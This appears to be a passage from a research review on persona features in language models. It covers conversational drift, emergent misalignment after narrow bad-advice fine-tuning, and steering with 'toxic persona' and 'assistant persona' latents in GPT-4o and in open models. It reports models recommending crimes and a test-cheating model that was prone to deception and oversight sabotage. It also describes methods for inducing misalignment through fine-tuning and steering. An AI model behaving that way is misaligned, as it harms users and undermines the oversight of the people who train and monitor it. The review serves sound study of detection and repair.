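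Across the 57 sessions, the gap was already present at the first of ten evenly spaced checkpoints and declined slightly afterwards. In a closer look at four Claude models, a clear gap appeared after a single agent step in Sonnet 4.5, by step 5 in Haiku 4.5 and by step 25 in Sonnet 4.6, while Opus 4.1 showed no clear drift within 1,500 steps. Shuffled and unrelated sessions had almost the same effect as the real history, which suggests that much of what researchers call drift is a response to the kind of text in the context more than to how the conversation developed.

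Ding and colleagues also tested some of the newest closed models in September 2026. The gap was 1.20 for Opus 5, 0.16 for Fable 5.1 and 0.01 for GPT-6. At least one recent frontier system therefore shows this kind of behavioural drift, but not all do.

The absolute size of the gap depends heavily on the judge. For Claude Sonnet 5, the average gap across all sessions was 0.165 with the main judge and ranged from −0.116 to 0.166 across five judges. The judges agreed more on how the models compared, consistently finding more drift in Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 than in Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8. All 23 models in the main comparison read a session that Claude had written, so some may have been imitating Claude's style.

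A reminder of about 78 tokens largely restored the usual Assistant manner. It required no access to the model's activations, so a developer could use it with a closed model. But it included the statement that the model had no aesthetic preferences, which partly supplied the desired answers. In a separate test of whether Sonnet 5 followed formatting instructions, a similarly structured exchange that did not mention the Assistant worked about as well.

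Qwen 3 32B is the only direct link between these behavioural results and the Assistant Axis. Its gap was positive in all 57 sessions and averaged 0.469. Ding and colleagues used the axis published by Lu and colleagues to steer Qwen back towards the Assistant. The projection recovered as intended, but the behaviour did not, and the judge's score fell by 0.24.

The result does not show that capping fails, because the researchers steered only layer 32, whereas capping worked best across eight later layers and had little effect at a single layer. They also tried just three nonzero strengths and did not check separately whether steering had made the text less fluent. The experiment does show that the Assistant's manner can change without a corresponding movement along the Assistant Axis. The drift observed in the closed models in *ContextEcho* is therefore weak evidence that their activations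 moved as Lu and colleagues describe.

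## Persona features that change under fine-tuning

OpenAI researchers have looked for persona features inside GPT-4o to learn why the model starts to behave like a villain after training on bad advice about a single topic. Other groups have since run similar experiments on Llama, Qwen and Gemma, so researchers can compare a closed commercial model with open ones claim by claim.

### Emergent misalignment

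In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The resulting model praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked about topics unrelated to code, a result they called emergent misalignment. In their main control, described in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026), they presented the same code as material for a security course, and most of the effect disappeared. The model therefore seems to learn from the apparent intent behind the code as well as from the code.

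*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect from training on wrong advice in eight other domains, including health, law and car maintenance. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o responded to a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme. Subtle errors in the training data caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones. A version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training was about as susceptible, so the effect can't simply be a loss of safety training.

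Wang and colleagues also trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for wrong answers. A reward is a single number and carries much less information than a written example, but this training also produced broad misalignment. They think this is because the reward draws on something the model already represents. Some of these models described themselves in their written reasoning as having a "bad boy persona".

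Misalignment rates from different studies are hard to compare. Betley and colleagues' insecure-code model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% on a broader set of 48. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that changing the judge or scoring threshold substantially changes the measured rate for the same outputs. Comparisons within a study, such as between steered and unsteered models, are more reliable.

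### Finding the features that changed

To find out what fine-tuning had changed inside GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues used model diffing, which compares a model's internal features before and after training. They first trained a sparse autoencoder on activations from the middle layer of GPT-4o while it processed pre-training text. Its dictionary has 2.1 million features, or latents. The diffing then had four steps:

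1. Run the original and the fine-tuned model on the same 44 prompts, and average each latent's activity in each model.
2. Subtract the averages and rank the latents by how much they rose. A latent that goes from 0.2 to 0.9 has risen by 0.7. The researchers kept the top 1,000.
3. Steer the original model with each of these latents, and keep the ones that cause the most misalignment while leaving at most 10% of answers incoherent. Check that subtracting the same latents makes the fine-tuned models less misaligned.
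4. Interpret the latents that remain by reading the texts that activate them most.

The subtraction is meaningful because both models share one dictionary, but sharing it also means the method can only show existing features getting stronger or weaker. It would miss any feature that fine-tuning created.

Ten latents passed these tests. The strongest is #10, numbered by its rank in the list of increases, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" latent. It is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters and on jailbreak prompts that ask the model to adopt a persona. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produces a comically evil character, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppresses their misalignment. Several of the other nine relate to sarcasm, including one for satirical bad advice.

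Different latents can cause different misbehaviour. The toxic persona latent makes GPT-4o recommend more illegal actions without reducing its accuracy, while a sarcasm latent does reduce it. Models trained on different kinds of bad data also activate different mixtures of latents.

Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o learned many characters in pre-training, some of them malicious or mocking. Fine-tuning that rewards bad advice can strengthen such a character, which makes other bad behavior more likely too. The steering results support this account, but they do not show how the latents interact to produce an answer.

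### Early warning and repair in GPT-4o

The rise in the toxic persona latent perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. This separation is weaker evidence than it appears, because the researchers had ranked the latents by their average rise across nine of the misaligned models.

A more informative test varied the share of bad examples in the training data. Misalignment appeared once 25% of the health data or 75% of the code data was bad, but the latent's activation had already risen substantially at 5%. It also rose in a version of GPT-4o trained to cheat on coding tests. That model scored 0% on the main misalignment test but was more prone to deception and oversight sabotage in further tests. It is unclear whether the rise at 5% was an early warning or a false alarm, since those models may not have been misaligned in any way.

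Wang and colleagues needed little data to repair a GPT-4o model trained on insecure code. They trained it further on secure code, and after 35 steps of four examples each, misalignment had fallen to 0.1%, a single ambiguous answer. (The paper gives the number of examples as both 120 and 200, but 35 steps of four would be 140.) Training on correct health advice instead worked nearly as well, reducing misalignment to 0.5%, but this model still wrote insecure code more often than the one repaired with secure code. Training on an unrelated topic seems to reduce broad misalignment more than it reduces the original habit of writing insecure code. On a wider set of tests, some misbehaviour had not returned to its original level after 180 steps.

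Differences in answer length may explain part of such quick recoveries. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) misaligned Qwen2.5-14B by training it on risky financial advice, then trained it on safe advice. About 40 safe examples sharply reduced misalignment, and the model then resisted a second round of bad training. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and the second round of bad training could misalign the model again. They did not retest GPT-4o, so it is unclear whether length also helps explain its quick repair.

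### The latent that falls most

The original analysis looked at latents whose activation rose. In OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (December 2025), Tom Dupre la Tour used the same dictionary to study the 1,000 latents whose activation fell most after bad-advice training. He steered the misaligned models with each latent, at a strength of 0.4 times the median length of the activations, to test whether restoring it would bring back good behaviour.

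The latent whose activation fell most under fine-tuning, #-1, was also the most effective at reducing misalignment when restored. Restoring it brought both misalignment and incoherent answers below 1% in every misaligned model tested. Restoring any of the other effective latents made the models less coherent. Many of those latents relate to answering questions or giving advice.

Several observations link latent #-1, which OpenAI calls the "assistant persona" latent, to the Assistant. It is most active on web pages that explain things to consumers in a tone like ChatGPT's. In chats, it peaks on the marker that opens each assistant message, where it is the most active latent in the dictionary. GPT-5 described answers steered towards it as "clear, neutral, practical advice" and answers steered away from it as "creative, abstract, and whimsical".

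Many of the latents whose activation fell during fine-tuning could re-align a misaligned model when restored, but suppressing them in the original GPT-4o caused little misalignment. Activating the toxic persona latent in the original model does cause misalignment, and suppressing it in a misaligned model re-aligns it. Dupre la Tour therefore describes the misaligned persona latents as driving misalignment and the assistant latents as protecting against it. He speculates that training a model to adopt any new persona suppresses the default one, but nobody had yet tested this with harmless personas.

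### Is it the Assistant Axis?

This latent resembles the Assistant Axis of Lu and colleagues. Steering a model towards either one makes it plainer and less harmful. Steering away from the latent produces whimsy, while steering away from the axis often produces a mystical, theatrical voice. Steering away from the axis raised the rate of harmful answers only slightly, just as suppressing protective latents rarely caused misalignment in GPT-4o.

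The axis and the latent come from very different procedures, though. Lu and colleagues found the axis by contrasting the Assistant with characters they chose in advance. The autoencoder learned the latent without labels, and OpenAI picked it out because bad-advice training weakened it. A different autoencoder might split it into several latents, and different training data might weaken another latent most.

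The latent and the axis may also track different things. The latent peaks just before the Assistant speaks, so it could mainly signal whose turn it is. The axis is computed from activations averaged over whole answers, so it could mainly reflect how the answer reads.

The obvious test is to build an Assistant Axis in GPT-4o and compute its cosine similarity with the latent's direction. OpenAI's post does not include this measurement. A high similarity would be good evidence that the two are closely related, but a low one would be harder to interpret because nearly perpendicular vectors can have similar effects on behaviour.

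### Checking the ranking with attribution

Model diffing steers only with latents that changed a lot, but a latent can change a lot without affecting behaviour. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) tried choosing latents by their estimated effect on the model's answers instead.

Let *L* be the loss on an answer, which is lower when the model finds the answer more likely. If a latent with direction *d* helped to produce the answer, then resetting the activation's projection ⟨*h*, *d*⟩ to its usual value ⟨*h̄*, *d*⟩ should raise *L*. This reset changes the projection by −⟨*h* − *h̄*, *d*⟩. If *g* is the gradient of *L* with respect to *h*, the loss changes at a rate of ⟨*g*, *d*⟩ per unit of projection. For a small change, multiplying the two gives

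Δ*L* ≈ −⟨*g*, *d*⟩⟨*h* − *h̄*, *d*⟩

Suppose the projection is 3, its usual value is 1, and the gradient is −0.2. Then Δ*L* ≈ −(−0.2)(3 − 1) = 0.4, so the answer would have been less likely without the latent. This approximation avoids running the model separately for each of about two million latents, which measuring Δ*L* exactly would require. The approximation becomes inaccurate when the gradient changes a lot between the two values.

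The researchers applied this method to an OpenAI model that had become broadly misaligned after training on inaccurate health information. They sampled 35 pairs of misaligned and aligned answers to the same prompts and ranked the latents by the difference in attribution. They then compared steering with the top 100 to steering with the top 100 from the older ranking by change in activity. More of the attribution latents affected misalignment, and their average effect was larger. The older ranking finds latents that affect misalignment, but it probably misses some of the strongest.

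The top latent by attribution represented provocative, outraged political rhetoric. It also ranked first in a second experiment, on a model that sometimes wrongly endorsed a user's beliefs. Steering with it increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable endorsement by 40%. A feature that has both effects is hard to describe as an evil character, so "persona" may be too specific a word for some of what fine-tuning strengthens.

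### The same experiment in four open models

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) repeated the diffing in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B, using public autoencoders with 131,000 to 262,000 latents, far fewer than OpenAI's. Wang and colleagues had compared fine-tuned models with the original GPT-4o. Vetter and colleagues instead trained one copy of each model on bad advice and another on good advice from the same field, then compared the two copies. This cancels out changes common to both copies, such as any increase in medical language from training on medicine.

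Models fine-tuned on bad medical, legal or security advice gave misaligned answers 17% to 35% of the time, compared with less than 0.5% for copies fine-tuned on good advice. In all four models, fine-tuning on bad advice strengthened features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play, and weakened features for refusal, empathy and the Assistant's identity. Most of the 200 features with the largest increases or decreases had no apparent connection with alignment.

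The researchers chose 126 promising features and steered the good-advice copies with each. The table shows how many features caused misalignment, and compares the strongest feature's effect with the worst result from fine-tuning in any of the three fields.

| Model | Features tried | Caused misalignment | Highest rate from steering | Highest rate from fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 29 | 9 | 62.1% | 35.0% |
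| Gemma 2 9B | 39 | 7 | 35.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 4 | 24.6% | 27.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 25 | 5 | 16.3% | 26.7% |

(The paper's own summary lists lower fine-tuning rates for Llama and Qwen than its full results do, which makes steering in Llama look stronger than fine-tuning.)

Gemma 3's top feature closely resembles GPT-4o's toxic persona latent. It activates on attempts to jailbreak the model into an evil mode, and steering with it produces a self-described "harmful assistant" with cruel plans. The top features in the other models have different labels: prescriptive gender morality in Gemma 2, propagandistic praise in Llama, and a Machiavellian strategist in Qwen. Based only on its label, Llama's feature sounds more like OpenAI's provocative latent than the toxic persona latent.

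Random features from the same lists of features that rose almost never caused coherent misalignment in the three models tested. Their average best rate was at most 0.2%, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the chosen features. But how far a feature had risen did not predict how well it steered in any of the four models. The attribution study also found that the features that change most need not be the ones that matter most.

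Steering also repaired misaligned models. In a Llama model fine-tuned on bad medical advice, strengthening a feature for claims about the Assistant's role cut misalignment from 22.9% to 1.7%. That feature is the closest counterpart in the open models to OpenAI's assistant latent. In Qwen and Gemma 2, strengthening features for safety warnings and polite uncertainty had similar effects. Steering repaired the open models less consistently than GPT-4o, especially after fine-tuning on bad security advice, and steering with the features that best caused misalignment in Qwen and Gemma 2 did not reliably remove it.

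Steering strengths did not carry over between models. The researchers tried values of 2 to 4 in Llama and 4,500 to 8,000 in Gemma 3 because the models and their dictionaries have very different scales.

### Human writing as training data

If villainous characters come from pre-training, human writing about villains might be enough to elicit them. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most activated the misalignment features, and found stories of dark characters, accounts of domination and mocking opinion pieces. The documents came from an open collection because the models' training data is secret.

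Fine-tuning on these documents, reformatted as answers to prompts, made the models incoherent far more often than misaligned. The researchers had GPT-4o-mini write new question-and-answer pairs based on the same documents. Training on these pairs raised misalignment to 10.4% in Gemma 3, with under 10% of answers incoherent. Pairs based on random documents produced 4.0% misalignment at the same learning rate. Pairs derived from a Gemma 3 feature also made Gemma 2 misaligned, so the data can transfer between models even though the steering strengths do not.

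Wang and colleagues had seen a similar result in GPT-4o when they trained it on flawed human-written code and answers. Misalignment was below 1% after they excluded training runs that left the model too incoherent. The result therefore holds for both small open-weight models and GPT-4o, though for different kinds of human text. It is unclear whether the question-and-answer format or the style of machine-written text explains the difference.

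### A shared direction in small models

According to Wang and colleagues, Anna Soligo and others looked for a single direction behind emergent misalignment in a 2025 study, without using a dictionary. They subtracted a small misaligned model's average activation on aligned answers from its average on misaligned ones. Adding the resulting vector to the original model made it misaligned, and removing the vector from many differently trained misaligned versions made them better behaved.

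Nadaf found a similar structure in Qwen2.5-14B before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf ran the same answer through the model twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt describing them as careful. Because the answer was identical, the difference in activations reflects how the model represents the speaker. This avoids a problem with role vectors, which mix a character with the text it produces. The differences from four unrelated topics overlapped about 650 times as much as random directions would.

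Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning cut misalignment from 27.7% to zero, while removing random ones had no effect. Adding them to the unmodified model raised misalignment to as much as 45.4%. However, removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the bad advice itself, so it may have worked by preventing that learning and not just its generalization to other behavior.

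Nadaf also found that three separately misaligned models shared a direction, with a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 expected by chance. All three began as the same Qwen model, so this does not show that Qwen and Llama share a direction. The educational control also did not work as it had in GPT-4o. Qwen gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time after training on insecure code, and 4.5% to 8.0% of the time after training on the same code framed as teaching material.

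Two other studies address why fine-tuning on a narrow task can change a model's behavior more broadly. In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) argue that a model can learn the narrow task alone, but that the general solution, broad misalignment, is more stable and efficient. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's activations on particular questions before fine-tuning to predict how aligned its answers to those questions would be afterward. Both results fit the idea that the original model makes some kinds of generalization easier than others.

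### Predicting the spread from text

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, asked whether different models follow the same rule for how far a fine-tuned behaviour spreads. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 14B and 7B, Llama 3 8B, OLMo-3 7B and Falcon Mamba 7B to give unsafe or sycophantic answers in one domain, then measured the same behaviour in others. Falcon Mamba carries information forward in a running state and has no attention layers, so it is not a transformer.

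If *p* is the rate of the behaviour in the training domain and *q* is the rate in another domain, their rule is

Φ⁻¹(*q*) ≈ α + βΦ⁻¹(*p*)

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The intercept α and slope β depend on the pair of domains. For example, if α = −0.5 and β = 0.6, a model that gives unsafe medical answers 50% of the time would have a predicted unsafe rate of Φ(−0.5) ≈ 31% in the other domain. If its unsafe rate in medicine were 84%, the prediction would be Φ(0.1) ≈ 54%.

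When the researchers pooled all five models, a line explained at least 90% of the variance for each of the 14 domain pairs in the main results. Predicting a model left out of the fit was harder, with a median R² of 0.94 for sycophancy but 0.67 for unsafe answers. When they trained the models on unsafe sports advice, OLMo's slope for medical questions was 0.16, compared with 0.39 to 0.66 for the other models.

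Changing the learning rate or other common training settings mostly moved a model along its line relating how much it learned a behaviour to how much that behaviour spread. Training only the last few layers lowered the slope for unsafe answers, so a model could learn the behaviour with less spread, but it did not lower the slope for sycophancy. In Qwen2.5-14B, steering produced the most unsafe answers at middle layers, but the slope showed no matching trend, so the best layers for steering a trait are not a guide to which layers to train to limit its spread.

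This evidence is mostly behavioural. It shows that emergent misalignment can occur outside transformers, but not that Falcon Mamba has a toxic persona feature. Researchers could run the same test on any closed model that customers can fine-tune, since it requires only text.

### What matches between GPT-4o and the open models

| Claim | GPT-4o | Open models |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow bad advice causes broad misalignment | yes | yes, in Llama, Qwen, Gemma, OLMo and Falcon Mamba |
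| Features for jailbreak personas and sarcasm rise | yes | yes, in Llama, Qwen and Gemma |
| Single features can cause or reduce misalignment | yes | yes, with weaker induction in Llama and Qwen |
| Restoring an assistant feature nearly removes misalignment | below 1% in all models tested | 1.7% in Llama after bad medical advice |
| Human-written data causes little coherent misalignment | yes | yes, in Llama and Gemma |
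| A small amount of good data quickly repairs the model | yes | largely disappears in Qwen2.5-14B when answer lengths match |
| An educational framing prevents most misalignment | yes | not in Qwen2.5-14B |
| The toxic feature rises before misalignment appears | yes | not tested by Vetter and colleagues |
| Removing persona directions during training prevents misalignment | not tested by Wang and colleagues | yes, in Qwen2.5-14B |
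| The amount of spread follows a shared line | not tested by Mukherjee and colleagues | approximately, in five models |

There is good evidence for the pattern and for the basic effect of steering in both open-weight models and GPT-4o. But GPT-4o is barely more capable than Llama 3.3 70B, so the agreement is only weak evidence that these findings hold in today's frontier systems.

The evidence for a shared structure is weaker. Vetter and colleagues knew OpenAI's results and prioritized features with similar labels, such as jailbreak personas and sarcasm. Their random control shows that these labels help identify features that matter, but someone who had never read about GPT-4o might not have chosen the same ones. However, three of the four Llama features that worked had also turned up in an earlier study that chose features differently.

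Features labeled "toxic persona" in GPT-4o and Gemma 3 may respond to quite different text. A fairer comparison would be to run the same large set of documents through both models and check whether the two features are active on the same ones, though only OpenAI could do this for GPT-4o.

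## Scale, architecture and training as reasons a finding might not carry over

Persona features behave similarly in GPT-4o and several smaller open models, but today's frontier systems differ from all of these in size, architecture and training. Lu and colleagues acknowledge this limit on their results. Their three target models are all dense, so every parameter helps process every token. They describe the models as having no reasoning training, and they switched off Qwen's thinking mode. They recommend repeating the work on frontier models, reasoning models, and mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token.

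Nobody seems to have published such a repeat as of October 2026. The evidence is indirect and mostly concerns emotions, refusals and problem-solving styles, not whole characters.

### Parameter count

A larger model has more layers and usually uses more numbers to represent each token, so it has room to represent characters in finer detail. If it uses that room, the differences between characters should spread over more directions. The three target models seem to fit this, since the number of components needed to describe the differences between roles rises with size. But the pattern could be due to chance, because three unrelated numbers fall in increasing order one time in six, or to other differences between the models, which come from different developers. To isolate the effect of size, researchers need to compare models of several sizes from one family.

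The closest such series concerns emotions. *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (Hollowell, 2026) compares Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Each model processed the same 205,200 short stories, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote to depict 171 emotions. Hollowell averaged the activations for each emotion, subtracted the average over all stories, and removed the main directions of variation in emotionally neutral dialogues. The first principal component of the resulting vectors tracks valence (how pleasant an emotion is), and the second tracks arousal (how activating it is). The table compares these components' correlations with human ratings to the values Anthropic reported for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

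| Model | Variance on first component | Correlation with valence | Correlation with arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B base | 31.6% | 0.711 | 0.499 |
| Gemma 2 9B base | 29.8% | 0.715 | 0.577 |
| Gemma 2 27B base | 26.7% | 0.720 | 0.668 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | about 27% | 0.81 | 0.66 |

The first component accounts for a smaller share of the variance as the models grow, the opposite of what Hollowell predicted before collecting the data, but its meaning stays much the same. If personas behaved like emotions, a frontier model would keep a recognisable first component, but other components would account for more of the variation between characters.

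Some of this agreement may come from the words in the stories. Hollowell also built emotion vectors from each model's token embeddings, the fixed numbers that represent each token before any layer has run. Even these vectors correlated with valence at 0.48 to 0.51. A linear map fitted on some of them could match the remaining emotions between any two of the models, so matching emotions across models may be an easy test to pass. The layers do add something, since the embedding vectors correlated with arousal at only 0.12 to 0.18.

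The layer at which an emotion's vector began to point towards the emotion's own word changed more abruptly with size. It did so after the first layer in the 2B and 9B models, but only at layer 23 of 46 in the 27B models. A rule such as "use the middle layer" could therefore pick out quite different stages of processing in models of different sizes. These models differ in training as well as size, because Google trained the 2B and 9B models to imitate a larger model and the 27B model from scratch.

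Single directions have been studied across a wider range of model sizes. Hollowell describes a study by Tagliabue, Dung and Berg that extracted a pain direction from 25 models. The direction separated painful sentences from matched controls about equally well in models from 2B to 72B parameters. Cooney and colleagues studied lie detectors in models with up to a trillion parameters, but the detectors' success with prompted lies did not carry over to hidden beliefs.

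### Does steering weaken with size?

A pattern could survive in a larger model while steering along it has less effect. Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, steered models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters towards and away from refusing harmful requests. They measured the change in multiple-choice answers and fitted a curve relating the peak effect *y* to the number of parameters *x*:

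*y* = 0.081 + 2.4*e*^(−0.42*x*)

With *x* in billions, the curve gives 0.21 for the 7B model, 0.09 for the 13B model and 0.08 for the 70B model. Nearly all of the decline is between the 7B and 13B models. A curve with three adjustable constants can pass through almost any three decreasing values, so its fit here is weak evidence about a model with a trillion parameters.

Ali and colleagues suggest that the vector has less effect in larger models because those models do more computation after it is added. Their scaling method might also explain some of the decline. They scaled the vectors to the average difference between activations for refusing and complying, whereas Lu and colleagues scaled theirs to the length of the activations. The vector added to the 70B model may therefore have been smaller relative to the model's activations.

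Other comparisons across model sizes give conflicting results. *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) compares OLMo 7B with OLMo 32B in 16 combinations of dataset and steering method, using a score that combines success, coherence and diversity. The smaller model did significantly better in 8 combinations and the larger in 2, with no clear difference in the other 6. But in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), the number of steerable concepts rose from 5 of 23 in a Pythia model with 160 million parameters to 9 of 23 in one with 6.9 billion. The mean effect of steering more than tripled, and both measures levelled off from 2.8 billion parameters onward. Perhaps steering improves with size while small models are still learning the concepts, then weakens in larger ones, but this is a guess because the studies measured different things.

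Differences between model families can easily hide any effect of size. In *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026), steering moved all nine models in the expected direction. But at similar strengths, steering towards happiness changed the happiness reading by 16 in Llama 3.2 3B base and by 7,591 in Gemma 3 1B base. Much of this gap reflects how unevenly each model's activations spread across directions, not how strongly the model represents emotion.

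### Mixture-of-experts layers

In a dense transformer, each layer has one feed-forward network, which processes every token. A mixture-of-experts layer has many smaller networks, called experts, and a router that chooses a few of them for each token. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a model with a trillion parameters, of which 35 billion are active for each token. Its active parameter count is close to the size of Qwen 3 32B, but its total is about 14 times the size of Llama 3.3 70B. Nobody knows whether the active count or the total matters for persona geometry, if either does.

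In a mixture-of-experts model, the residual stream still runs through the whole model, so researchers can average and subtract activations as they do in a dense model. Steering could behave differently because it changes the activations the router uses to choose experts. A small push might leave that choice unchanged, while a slightly larger one could bring in different experts and change the output abruptly. Role vectors could also be less uniform if the model's tokens pass through different experts when it plays a pirate than when it plays an accountant.

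Two studies suggest that mixture-of-experts models may pack their features differently from dense models, though neither study concerns personas. Herbst, Lee and Wermter (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, found that neurons inside experts are less likely than neurons in dense networks to respond to several unrelated things, and that the gap grows as the router selects a smaller share of experts. Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, studied superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. They found that the account developed for dense models does not fit mixture-of-experts models, and that the ratio of active to total experts describes these models better.

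No published study seems to have mapped persona space in a large mixture-of-experts model such as Qwen3-235B-A22B, gpt-oss-120b, or the largest DeepSeek, Kimi or GLM models. The closest study is Zeng and colleagues' audit of the small gpt-oss-20b, which found that many trait directions still worked.

### What the J-space experiments measured

Some open-model measurements cover large mixture-of-experts models, but they concern words rather than personas. They use the Jacobian lens, the method from Anthropic's research on Claude that Yoo and colleagues applied to the Assistant Axis. Elie extended the method to open models in *J-space, open models*, which has a prominent warning that an AI model, Fable, ran the experiments almost autonomously and wrote the article. Elie is also not an expert in the field, and the numbers need independent confirmation.

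The lens nudges the activations at one layer and records how the last layer responds on average. This gives a direction for each of 4,096 common tokens that makes the model more likely to produce that token. To compare two models, let *V* be the centred table of these directions, with one row per token. The product *K* = *VV*ᵀ contains the relation between every pair of tokens, and it stays the same if all the directions rotate together. The similarity between models A and B is the cosine between their tables:

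CKA(A, B) = ⟨*K*_A, *K*_B⟩ / (‖*K*_A‖ ‖*K*_B‖)

Two independent measurements of one model score about 0.997, while two different models compared at matching depths score about 0.5 to 0.7.

*Inkling J-space lens (n=250, all-layer)* (2026) applies the method to Inkling, a mixture-of-experts model with about 950 billion parameters. Measurements from two separate halves of the prompts agreed at 0.997, so internal measurements can be stable at that size. *Laguna-XS-2.1 J-lens* (2026) compares two versions of a mixture-of-experts model with about 33 billion parameters. The similarity between the two versions was just 0.638, within the range for unrelated models. Storing the expert weights at lower precision lowered the similarity by only 0.008, about as much as changing the prompts. The comparison relies on code from the same repository as Elie's experiments, so the same caution applies.

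The two versions' token vectors are nearly perpendicular, so the developer may have trained the newer version largely from scratch. Their layers were still organised alike, with a correlation of 0.990 between the patterns of similarity across depth. If persona directions behave like these token vectors, a developer could not reuse a persona vector after such an update, even if the new version had a very similar structure.

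### Reasoning training

A reasoning model writes a chain of thought before it answers. This text is often not written for a reader, so its voice may differ from the Assistant's. If the model thinks for 2,000 tokens and answers in 200, a role vector averaged over the whole output gives the chain of thought ten times the weight of the answer, so researchers have to decide which part defines the character.

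Lu and colleagues had to switch off Qwen 3 32B's thinking mode, but doing so may not remove the effects of its reasoning training. *Thinking Leakage* (2026) reports that when researchers further trained hybrid models with thinking off, the models' activations moved towards those of the thinking mode. The correlation between this movement and accuracy was 0.92, compared with 0.25 for movement towards the kind of clean solution that follows a chain of thought.

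In *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?*, Herrmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) tracked persona directions while models were thinking. Their eight personas are problem-solving styles, such as planner, explorer and verifier. They built the vectors with the usual trait pipeline, but for reasoning models they used only the tokens after the chain of thought. They then measured projections onto these vectors at every token on questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge.

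The effective rank of the eight vectors measures how many independent directions they span. One such measure is (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ², where λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the directions' weights. Two equal weights give 2, and weights of 3 and 1 give 16/10 = 1.6.

| Model | Reasoning model | Effective rank | Accuracy without steering | Accuracy with steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | no | 3.74 | 63.3% | 64.1% |
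| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | yes | 2.83 | 62.3% | 64.5% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | yes | 2.68 | 53.0% | 38.5% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B | yes | 1.85 | 44.4% | 48.8% |

The vectors overlap more in all three reasoning models, which reasoning training might explain. The contrast between the first two rows is the most informative because both models build on Qwen2.5-14B. But the comparison includes only one model without reasoning training, and the extraction used different parts of the output for the two kinds of model.

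It is also doubtful that the projections measured the intended personas. They predicted answer correctness about as well as projections on random directions did. In two of the four models, they were worse at identifying a paragraph's style than a baseline that always ranked the most common styles first. Steering chosen personas at chosen paragraphs helped three models slightly and badly damaged Phi-4-reasoning, so the effect did not replicate across models even within one study.

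*Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) found that a probe could predict with over 90% accuracy, before a model had written any reasoning, whether the model would call a tool. The probe's accuracy fell during the chain of thought. Qwen3-4B was also easier to steer with thinking on than off. A persona monitor might likewise lose accuracy during thinking, when interventions have more influence.

Behavioural drift has no simple relation to whether a model is a reasoning model. Across 23 models, Ding and colleagues found both strong and weak drift among reasoning and non-reasoning models alike.

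### Long reinforcement learning on agentic tasks

Developers also train frontier models by reinforcement learning on long tasks, such as fixing a software project over hundreds of steps. The reward depends mostly on whether the task succeeds, and need not favour the voice taught in earlier post-training. Over a long run, the default character could become more like an engineer talking to itself than a consultant talking to a customer. An Assistant average from 240 questions about opinions and attitudes might then be a poor guide to the model's character halfway through a task.

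Reinforcement learning can affect personas, since rewarding o3-mini for wrong answers made it broadly misaligned. No published study seems to have compared persona space before and after long agentic training.

*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) uses steering vectors to reproduce reasoning gains from reinforcement learning, which suggests that part of the training's effect can act like a fixed addition to the model's activations. The vectors transferred only partly between closely related models. In a Qwen2.5 base model, vectors from the instruct version produced 38% of the gain that the model's own vectors did, and vectors from the mathematics version produced 32%. Directions that post-training creates may therefore transfer less well than those that base and instruct models share.

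Text length alone can change a result. In Elie's experiments, nudging a middle layer of a Qwen model had 56% as much effect after 96 tokens as after 12 when the texts were 128 tokens long, and 26% as much when they were 4,096 tokens long. A result from short replies may likewise not hold for an agent that works for hours.

### Deliberate character training

Some developers train the Assistant to have a particular personality, using written principles or examples of how it should behave. This would directly change one end of the Assistant Axis. If a developer made its Assistant playful and poetic, the default persona might move closer to bard-like personas, and steering towards the Assistant would no longer make the model plainer. Such training might also make the character harder to dislodge. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training only loosely tethers models to the Assistant, but they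 studied three models whose developers may have put less effort into training the character.

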